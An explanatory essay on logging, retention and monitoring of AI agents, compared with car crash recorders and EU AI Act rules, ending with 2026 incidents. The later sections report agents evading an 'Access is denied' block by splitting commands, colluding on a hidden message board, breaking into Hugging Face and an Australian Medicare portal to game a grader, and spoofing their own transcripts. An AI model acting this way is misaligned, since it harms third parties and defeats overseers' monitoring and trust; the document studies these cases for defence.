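Operators often learn only after a failure what they should have recorded. Remote configuration then lets them change the recording settings, as Microsoft did with crash reports and Tesla with its classifiers. For software that uses language models, a common tool is the feature flag, a setting on a server that switches part of a program on or off for chosen users.

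In *LLM logging*, GitLab, a platform for software developers, forbids its programmers to log users' inputs and full prompts without explicit permission. On GitLab's own website, a flag named `expanded_ai_logging` controls this logging for each user. The same line of code can log the prompt and other optional details when the flag is on, but logs only the required fields when it is off. Organisations that run GitLab on their own machines have a separate setting for the whole installation.

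This kind of flag limits detailed logging to the people who need it. But if support staff turn it on only after a user complains, they have to wait for the failure to happen again, as with Microsoft's follow-up requests.

OpenTelemetry has a more general tool, the Open Agent Management Protocol (OpAMP), which Splunk donated to the project in 2022. The "agents" in its name are programs that collect monitoring data, not AI agents. An operator uses it to send new settings, such as a different sampling rate, from one server to all the collectors. As CNCF's *Operating OpenTelemetry at Scale with OpAMP* (2026) explains, a small supervisor program next to each collector saves the new settings and restarts the collector. If the collector doesn't start, the supervisor restores the last settings that worked.

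For very large fleets, a gateway can combine connections, so that 100,000 collectors reach the server through 100 gateways. In July 2026 OpAMP was still in beta and the gateway was in alpha. OpenTelemetry's Java library can also receive settings over OpAMP, which lets an operator turn on detailed logging inside an application. The library has to apply new settings without a restart, because restarting the application would interrupt its users, while restarting a collector is acceptable.

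When logging rules can change at any time, each record should include the version of the rules that selected it. Suppose an operator keeps a 1% baseline sample in the first week and finds 10 failures of a fairly common kind, then raises the rate to 5% in the second week and finds 50. Dividing each count by its sampling rate gives an estimated 1,000 failures in both weeks. An analyst who doesn't know the rate changed would conclude that failures had increased fivefold.

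The time the server sent new rules doesn't reliably show which rules a collector was using. Some collectors may have been offline, and others may have failed to start and gone back to the old settings. OpAMP can help detect this, because in the example set-up in OpenTelemetry's *Management* each supervisor reports both the settings it received and those in effect. But an analyst who reads a trace a year later may no longer have those reports, whereas a version number recorded in the trace will still be there.

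### The case for recording every run

Some engineers would avoid most of these rules by recording every agent run. Sentry's *Sampling Strategies* recommends this to its customers for two reasons. Sentry uses head sampling, so at a 10% sampling rate the customer can't see 90% of agent failures. The model calls in a run also cost orders of magnitude more than recording them, so skipping the recording saves very little.

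A rough calculation supports the second argument. Two megabytes of text is about 500,000 tokens, so at $3 per million tokens, the 10,000 agents' model calls cost about $15,000 an hour. Storing that hour's 20 gigabytes for a month would cost about 50 cents at the price McKenzie and colleagues paid. A monitoring service charges more than plain storage because it also makes the data searchable, but even at $1 per gigabyte the record would cost $20.

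Sentry sells such a service and benefits when customers send it more data, and its page gives no prices for the comparison. Its first argument is also weaker against tail sampling, which can keep all runs with a known sign of failure. tianpan.co calls keeping everything untenable for any serious agent system, but it gives no figures either. The arithmetic supports Sentry's position for agents that produce mostly text, but it would be different for agents that record screenshots or video, or for an operator who wanted to keep activations.

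Recording every run can also be hard to set up. When a web page starts the agent, the first span belongs to the web request, and Sentry's software must decide whether to record it before it knows that an agent will run. The customer therefore has to list every web address that leads to an agent. In Sentry's example, all other traffic is recorded at a 20% rate, so if a programmer forgets to list a new agent's address, Sentry loses four out of five of its runs. For customers who can't record everything, Sentry suggests logging a few figures for every model call, such as the number of tokens and the delay, but those figures would have looked normal for the wrong booking.

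An operator who records every run still needs triggers to decide which ones people should read. After the traveller complains, an engineer can search the past six weeks for other bookings with ambiguous dates, but only if the operator recorded the messages and the tools' arguments. OpenTelemetry's default settings omit both, so an operator who uses them to record every run has a complete list of model and tool calls but can't find out which dates users asked for.

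## Rules on what must be recorded and how long it may be kept, 2006 to 2026

Operators of AI agents can mostly choose what to record. Carmakers have had less freedom since 2006, when NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) set uniform requirements for devices that save a few seconds of driving data around a crash. The US rule doesn't require carmakers to fit a recorder, but any they do fit must comply. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had a compliant one.

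### A change of 8 kilometres an hour

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023) requires a car to make a permanent record when its forward speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. If the car also records sideways changes in speed, the same threshold applies to them.

Since 8 km/h is 2.22 metres a second, the threshold corresponds to an average deceleration of

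2.22 / 0.15 = 14.8 m/s²

or about 1.5 times gravity. Very hard braking, at 1 times gravity, changes the speed by only 5.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds, so it doesn't set off the recorder.

This prevents many false alarms, but the trigger can miss a collision with anything much lighter than the car. Suppose a 1,800 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian and the two briefly move together. The car's speed falls to 1,800 × 50 / 1,875 = 48 km/h. This drop of 2 km/h is a quarter of the change needed, although the pedestrian may die. Some groups that commented on the 2024 rule asked NHTSA to revise the threshold to cover such crashes.

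Like Hindsight, the recorder keeps recent data in a temporary buffer and saves them only when the trigger fires. For the 5 seconds before the crash, the record includes the car's speed and the use of the accelerator and brake, sampled twice a second. During the crash, it includes the change in speed, sampled 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second. It has no sound or pictures. One field shows whether the recorder saved the complete file, so an investigator can recognise a partial record.

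Carmakers must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. Unlike the plaintiffs in Benavides v. Tesla, an investigator with access to the car therefore doesn't depend on the manufacturer to search its own servers. But the required data don't show whether a driver-assistance system was on or what it had detected.

### Five seconds or twenty

In 2004 NHTSA proposed keeping 8 seconds of data from before a crash, but it settled on 5 after carmakers and others commented. Congress later asked the agency to study how much time investigators need. Researchers at Virginia Tech found in recorder data that a 5-second recording missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of those in which a car left the road.

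These percentages are uncertain. SAE International, an engineering organisation, objected that few of the recorders had stored steering data. The researchers also counted the start as missed whenever the wheel was already turned 5 seconds before the crash, though some of those cars may only have been following a bend.

The researchers then used recordings of ordinary driving to measure how long drivers' actions lasted:

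| Situation | Half lasted no longer than | 90% lasted no longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching another car from behind | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Approaching and crossing an intersection | 12.6 to 15.1 s | 16.0 to 18.6 s |
| Drifting out of a lane and recovering | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

The intersection figures depend on the number of lanes. They are the main reason for the new 20-second requirement, since 12.3 seconds would have covered 90% of the other cases. General Motors argued that 8 seconds was more than enough. SAE expected most of the additional data to show a car driving steadily.

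NHTSA's 2024 rule also raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 times a second, because a driver can press and release the brake between two samples half a second apart. Each measurement now needs 201 samples to cover 20 seconds at the new rate, instead of 11 to cover 5 seconds at the old one. For the seven measurements affected, that adds 1,330 values, or about 1.3 kilobytes. General Motors estimated that its record would grow from about 720 to 8,260 bytes, but it assumed it would save all 46 of its measurements at the higher rate, which the rule doesn't require.

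The car's crash recorder needs very little memory compared with an AI trace. Keeping it powered is harder, because a crash may cut the car's power and the recorder needs enough reserve energy to finish writing. NHTSA estimated that a larger capacitor would cost about two cents, but manufacturers said a bigger part could force them to redesign and retest the unit.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gave manufacturers more time by replacing the original deadline of September 2027 with a gradual introduction. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers and altered vehicles. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry $36 million to $90 million. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay because full compliance would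 come more than a decade after the deadline set by Congress.

NHTSA's position is weaker because the rule does not require carmakers to use recorders. The carmakers' association warned that the 2027 deadline might lead some companies to switch theirs off, so a stricter requirement could have produced fewer records.

### Protecting serious crashes from later ones

*UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from UNECE, the United Nations body that writes common vehicle rules, uses nearly the same speed threshold. It also requires a recording when a car activates a device that protects people outside it, such as a hood that lifts when the car hits a pedestrian, even if the car barely slows down. The European Union has required recorders under this regulation in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024.

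The regulation sets separate conditions for recording an event and for protecting the record from being overwritten. The recorder must have room for at least three events. When it is full, a new event normally replaces the oldest one, but the recorder locks any event in which an airbag deployed or a pedestrian-protection device activated. In a car without a single-use restraint for frontal crashes, the recorder also locks any frontal impact that changes the car's speed by more than 25 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

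For privacy, the regulation leaves out the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's identity, and the date and time. An investigator therefore needs other evidence to connect a record with a crash. One clue is the number of times the car has been switched on. If the count was 4,210 at the crash and 4,212 when the investigator read the data, the car has been switched on only twice since the crash.

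These recorders were designed for crashes, so they capture little about the software that was driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, a page on a vehicle-regulation website, describes a proposal to also record interventions by driver-assistance systems and to sample some data more often.

### When the software is driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to UN News (2026), vehicles must have a data storage system for automated driving, and manufacturers must monitor and report how the vehicles perform after sale.

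According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group on this storage system defined its main purposes as evaluating safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. Courts could also use the data to decide liability, but that was not its main purpose. Another GlobalAutoRegs page describes a proposed amendment to the draft that would require images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. These images could show an object that the software had failed to recognise, which a list of detected objects would omit.

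The European Commission also proposed a trigger based on time to collision in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The usual formula is

time to collision = distance / closing speed

A car moving at 10 metres a second will reach a stationary car 20 metres ahead in 2 seconds if it doesn't slow down or turn. A trigger set to record at 2 seconds before a predicted collision would capture this case even if the car stopped in time, so engineers could study a near miss that a crash recorder would not save.

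It would also fire during some ordinary driving. Stopping from that speed in 20 metres means decelerating at only 2.5 m/s², which is normal when approaching a queue at traffic lights. If the software doesn't detect the other car, it has no distance to put into the formula.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 leaves cars almost entirely to the vehicle rules. Its logging duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. An agent that books flights would not normally be classed as high-risk.

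Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. For most systems, the Act specifies no fields, numerical threshold or buffer length. It leaves open whether a recruitment system must log every application it assesses or could log some only when a trigger fires. Logging only software errors would be hard to defend, because the system can wrongly reject an applicant without a software error.

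The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A match is effectively the trigger for recording the input, so the Act guarantees better evidence of false matches than of missed ones. If the system wrongly identifies a passer-by, the log must contain the image, but if it fails to recognise the person it was looking for, the log need only contain the time and the database.

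Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using their systems to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. This must be at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months would be long enough for the traveller with the wrong booking, but may be too short for a rejected job applicant who learns of possible discrimination a year later.

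Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents, such as serious harm to a person's health, no later than 15 days after becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the cause. These deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so reporting under Article 73 depends on the monitoring under Article 72.

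Most of these rules have yet to affect high-risk systems in practice. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard still in draft in 2025, is meant to supply some of the missing detail by defining common capabilities and an information model for AI system logs. It could specify what a log entry should look like, but a provider would still have to know which events signal a risk in its own system.

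### Minimisation and contracts without storage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. It also limits how long an operator may keep the data in a form that identifies people, but sets no general number of days. An operator can't justify storing every conversation for years merely because one might turn out to be useful.

A trigger gives the operator a reason to keep each record. The baseline sample is harder to justify because almost all of its conversations show no sign of trouble. The operator can argue that it needs some of them to find out what the trigger misses. That argument is stronger for a small sample with a fixed deletion date than for an open-ended archive.

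Some business customers avoid the question by contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer arrangements, usually called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store the customer's prompts and answers after processing them. The chance that the provider keeps the record, one term in the formula for a usable record, is then zero however good the trigger is. The customer can keep its own copy of the text, but not of the activations.

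Anthropic's version has an exception that lets it keep the results of its safety classifiers. Without the text, a reviewer can't tell whether a high score was correct, so the provider can't use these runs to measure its classifiers' false positives.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A court can override an operator's deletion schedule. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their conversations. If so, the surviving logs would have been a biased sample.

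OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld it in June. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business use of OpenAI's API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. These customers were exempt because OpenAI either stored no logs for them or had agreed to different terms in their contracts.

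The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. OpenAI could return to its normal deletion schedule, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case and continue saving logs from accounts the publishers had identified.

In November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a random sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A sample of that size would contain about 200 examples of a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, but it would have a one-in-seven chance of containing no examples of a failure that happens once in ten million.

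### Keeping flagged conversations longer

Instead of using a trigger to decide whether to record a conversation, a provider can record all conversations and use the trigger to decide when to delete each one. This resembles the locked events in a crash recorder. Policies that Anthropic and Google published in 2025 for their consumer chatbots contained versions of it:

| Chatbot | Ordinary period | Longer period for selected conversations |
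|---|---|---|
| Claude, user does not allow training | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the conversation | Up to 2 years if a safety classifier flags it, and up to 7 years for the classifier's scores |
| Claude, user allows training | Up to 5 years | 7 years for the scores of flagged conversations |
| Gemini, default settings | 18 months | Up to 3 years if human reviewers have selected it, even if the user deletes it |

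Keeping everything for 30 days gives the trigger more time. A tail sampler has to select runs within seconds or minutes, whereas a provider with 30 days of records can apply a slow classifier overnight, or a new one to last week's conversations.

Keeping the flagged runs also takes little space. If the trigger flags 5,000 of the service's million daily runs and the service keeps each one for two years, it holds 3.65 million records, which is less than four days of its full traffic.

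The weakness is that these safety classifiers, like the probes for cyberattacks and biological weapons, are designed to detect misuse. A conversation in which the model gives an honest user dangerous medical advice may therefore be deleted on the ordinary schedule. A provider that wanted to study its model's mistakes would also need to keep conversations longer when there were other signs of a problem, such as a complaint or a correction by the user.

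### Clio and the single rare failure

In 2024 Anthropic described another approach, a system called Clio that looks for patterns in conversations without having people read them. Claude summarises each conversation and is told to leave out private details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar summaries similar lists, and uses the lists to group the summaries. Claude writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into broader topics. Clio removes groups with too few users and checks the descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them.

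Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measures how well Clio describes common uses, but not what share of rare failures it finds.

In real traffic, Clio found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Their conversations formed a visible group, although none looked especially suspicious on its own. Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's other safety classifiers, which had sometimes flagged job seekers asking for help with their own CVs and players asking about fights in Dungeons & Dragons.

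The features that protect privacy also hide isolated cases. Ten wrong flight bookings among thousands of correct ones would probably join a large group such as "help with booking travel", and the summary might not mention the date. Even if Clio put the ten in their own group, it could remove that group for having too few users. If the minimum were 100 users, for example, a failure that affects ten different people a day would take ten days to reach it in complete traffic and about 1,000 days in a 1% sample.

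Clio is therefore better suited to finding a new kind of common problem, for which engineers can then write a trigger.

### How much longer is worth it

The case for keeping more rests on failures that people discover late. Suppose the time until discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days. The share of failures whose records still exist when someone discovers them is then

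1 − e^(−*T*/20)

where *T* is the retention period in days. Keeping records for 30 days covers 78% of failures, 60 days covers 95% and 90 days covers 99%. For the service with ten serious failures a day, extending the period from 60 to 90 days saves about 0.4 more of them a day and means holding another 30 million conversations.

In practice, some harms may come to light much later than most. Harm from a biased recruitment system, for example, can take years to become apparent. The people affected may need the logs to prove it, so deleting them in such cases mainly protects the operator.

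But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A thief could steal any stored conversation, an employee could misuse it, or a court could demand it, as OpenAI's users found. Users who expect their words to be kept for years may stop asking the questions they most need answered reliably. The operator also has to search and secure a larger archive, and nearly all the additional records are harmless.

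These arguments allow different retention periods for different runs. The example service could keep all runs for 60 days, a random 1% for six months, and flagged runs for two years. The last two groups together would hold about 5.5 million records, compared with 60 million in the first.

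## Laboratories' monitoring and the incidents of 2026

Keeping records longer helps only if a person or program examines them before they are deleted. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered the computers of outside organisations without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had records of what their agents did, but took between nine days and about three months to notice the break-ins.

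### Reading every coding session

OpenAI was already monitoring coding agents that its employees use. These agents can reach certain company systems and, in some cases, try to change the code of their own safeguards. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it checks them, and IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises the account.

After each session, a monitor built on the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, the monitor assigns it a category and a severity level. Suspicious sessions go to people on OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams. No human reviews the others, which limits the intrusion into employees' conversations.

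The monitor checks nearly all traffic, and OpenAI uses this trigger to choose what people read. Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic goes unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups, but 0.1% of 20 million sessions would still be 20,000.

OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 set off an alert of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim. If the total was 20 million, one session in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. These alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read the sessions carefully.

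One case shows what such a monitor can add to the simpler triggers for agents. An agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it, including disguising suspicious content and splitting a forbidden command into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to a permitted method. A trigger on tool errors might have flagged the first refusal, along with many harmless ones, and a check of the final result would have found nothing. OpenAI discovered that its own instructions had encouraged the agent and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

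### What the absence of alerts can prove

By the rule of three, 20 million runs without a top-level alert mean that the rate of such alerts is probably below 3 / 20,000,000, or 1.5 in 10 million. This is a limit on alerts. To get a limit on failures, one has to divide by the monitor's recall *r*:

highest failure rate = 0.00000015 / *r*

| Recall | Highest failure rate | Failures in 20 million runs |
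|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 in 10 million | 3 |
| 50% | 3 in 10 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1.5 in a million | 30 |
| 1% | 1.5 in 100,000 | 300 |

The last column is 3/*r* because the number of runs cancels out. Another five quiet months would halve the highest possible failure rate, but the number of serious failures that could have gone unnoticed over the whole ten months would still be 3/*r*.

OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many failures its monitor misses in real traffic. The latest monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several ways. The monitor could also catch a much smaller share of scheming than of ordinary rule-breaking, since a scheming agent has a reason to hide what it is doing.

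The best evidence of the monitor's recall in real use is that it flagged every session that OpenAI's employees had separately reported as a problem. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK doesn't give. With 10 reports, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still have a 5.6% chance of catching them all. With 100 reports, even a monitor that misses 3% would have only a 4.8% chance.

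Two independent ways of finding failures can also be used to estimate the total, a method that biologists use to count animals. If the monitor finds *M* failures, employees find *E*, and *B* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *M* × *E* / *B*

When the monitor flags everything that employees report, *B* equals *E*, so *N* equals *M* and the monitor seems to have missed nothing, even if it has missed other failures. The method assumes that failures employees don't report are no harder for the monitor to find than those they do. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous failures and 100 hidden ones. The monitor flags all the conspicuous ones and none of the hidden ones, and employees report 20 of the conspicuous ones. The formula gives 100 × 20 / 20 = 100, half the true number.

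The match is therefore good evidence that the monitor catches what people notice. The monitor also found incidents that employees had not reported, so using it is better than relying on their reports alone. These results do not show how many failures both the monitor and the employees missed.

### The signs before the break-in

The March figures covered coding sessions, but the most serious known failure of OpenAI's agents happened in tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant them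 to work separately.

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents with the attack:

| Date | Sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | In early July, the leaders of incident response still don't know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | Staff trace the scanning to the test and advise that it can continue |
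| 5 July | Monitoring reports a problem with the package store, which has stopped working | Staff find that agents have taken control of it, shut it down and close the known routes; tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Staff correctly worked out that agents in a test were using the package store to exchange messages and to get into the network, but decided that the run did not need to stop. A more accurate classifier would not have changed that decision.

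The alert on 19 July led to the discovery almost by accident, because it concerned different actions, aimed at OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face was over. OpenAI reports no alert about the attack itself. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

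Without the later activity, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. Similarly, a trigger that fires on a second crash can lead investigators to the record of the first.

### Six days with the records

OpenAI then let outside investigators examine what it had kept. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned during six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

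They worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, often over millions of tokens. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents had probably broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, because the agents believed it would check how they had obtained an answer.

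A list of network connections could have shown that the agents reached Hugging Face, but little about why. The chain of thought was especially valuable here because it showed, for example, that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that can miss agents that contributed in ways nobody had thought to search for. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every agent in the test that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expanded and revised their report considerably as they received more data.

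They tested how complete the new set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An operator could use the same method on any archive with a second record of the same events, since one record can reveal gaps in the other.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the order of events. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agent's software environment had been reset. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

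The third weakness is that agents sometimes falsified part of the record. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, they had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. In one case the visible command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, apparently meant to deceive the scoring program rather than people. But their search missed some known cases, and a more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

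OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs given to its graders and monitors. Both accounts can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received, or if the companies count different attempts. Either way, an operator should record an agent's tool calls on a machine the agent can't alter, and keep a second record, such as a network log, for comparison.

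Reading the transcripts was much harder than storing them. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. This was roughly $300 per transcript, though the sum also covers experiments. One agent missed a large part of the data for a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

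The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved. In this case, the investigators could interview researchers but could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI also limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May and the alert on 19 July. The company's own investigation and planned changes were outside their remit too.

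### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI already had a program that could have read these transcripts as the agents wrote them, but it had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding rather than research runs such as these tests. The tens of millions of sessions without a top-level alert were therefore no evidence about research runs, where the failure happened. The company had also switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that the tests would show the models' maximum capabilities.

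In August, OpenAI claimed that the monitor it had deployed by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The dates make this plausible. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By a day earlier, they had been using their new message board for about 36 hours, and many had written openly about it in their chains of thought, including one that wrote, "We've found other agents!"

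The claim is still weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after studying the incident, and says that hindsight had helped its reviews find more of this kind of behaviour. It gives no false positive rate for the new monitor, and a rate that would be harmless in coding sessions might produce too many alerts in tests where agents constantly look for shortcuts. METR did not check the claim either, because its investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

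An alert a day in advance would have helped only if someone had stopped the tests, and staff had already received an alert two weeks in advance.

### Other break-ins, found by searching old runs

OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest had happened in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment had left the connection open.

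The search was quick because Anthropic had kept the transcripts and now knew what to look for. Before that, it had monitored some high-risk tests, sometimes as they ran. But it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). With six bad runs, a random 10% sample has a 47% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 39% of all runs.

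In one case, even a review soon after the run could have been too late. A model published a harmful software package that stayed on a public website for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. If a monitor starts only when the run ends and then takes up to 30 minutes, most of that damage may already have happened. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A simple trigger for any internet connection might have been enough, since the environment was supposed to be closed.

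The third case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a search of "billions" of test and training runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI ran this search because of the Hugging Face incident.

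There were signs during this incident too. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report on the breach of an Australian government website, cites Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement that the system repeatedly blocked the agent before the agent found a way around. A trigger on repeated refusals might have flagged the run, along with many harmless ones.

The three cases whose dates are known compare as follows:

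| Case | When it happened | When the company found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | An alert about later activity, and stored files that matched Hugging Face's findings |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | A search of 141,006 test transcripts |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | A search of past test and training runs |

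Google's case is harder to compare because the Ukrainian report gives neither the date of discovery nor the records that revealed it. According to the report, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, and this was considered the first known case of an AI model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, however, so which known incident came first depends partly on how far back each company has searched.

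All the dated discoveries followed from one victim noticing an attack. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its agents, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search, and OpenAI's search then uncovered the Medicare breach. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. An AI company that relied on outside complaints would have missed most of these cases.

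### Recorded, flagged and acted on

The earlier formula ended with a usable record. To stop a failure in time, an operator also needs someone to act:

P(stopped in time) = P(recorded) × P(alert in time, given a record) × P(staff act, given an alert)

If, for illustration, these chances are 95%, 80% and 50%, the operator stops 38% of failures. Raising the second to 95% brings the total to 45%, while raising the third to 90% brings it to 68%. The incidents of 2026 include problems with each factor, as well as failures that companies found only because they searched much later:

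| Cause | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded | Parts of transcripts lost in resets | Copying each step to another machine at once |
| No trigger | No chain-of-thought monitor on OpenAI's research runs | Monitoring every run in which an agent can use tools |
| Alert without action | The scan detected on 27 June | A rule that says when staff must stop a run |
| Discovery only by later search | The Medicare breach and Anthropic's three incidents | Searching old runs regularly, without waiting for news from elsewhere |

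Missing records were the smallest of these problems. The investigators at OpenAI had records of most of the relevant activity, and Anthropic found its six runs within a day. The companies lacked clear rules for responding and programs to examine the records promptly. Many of the methods in the previous sections save storage, which these companies already had enough of.

Searching records afterwards is too late to prevent harm, and a failure somewhere else usually prompts the search. Such a search also works only if the records have been kept. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the April incident in July.

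Failure to act on alerts is harder to fix with better software, partly because ignoring an alert is usually right. In the earlier example service, a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be correct 99.8% of the time. Anthropic found a related problem in its checks on training environments, the tasks on which it trains its models. Automated monitors had flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

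In the Medicare case, both OpenAI and the Australian government had delays of this kind. OpenAI took 29 days after recording the breach to tell the government. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, but should have shared its early findings sooner. It sent the warning to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff there first looked at it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute took nine days to learn of the breach, according to Information Age.

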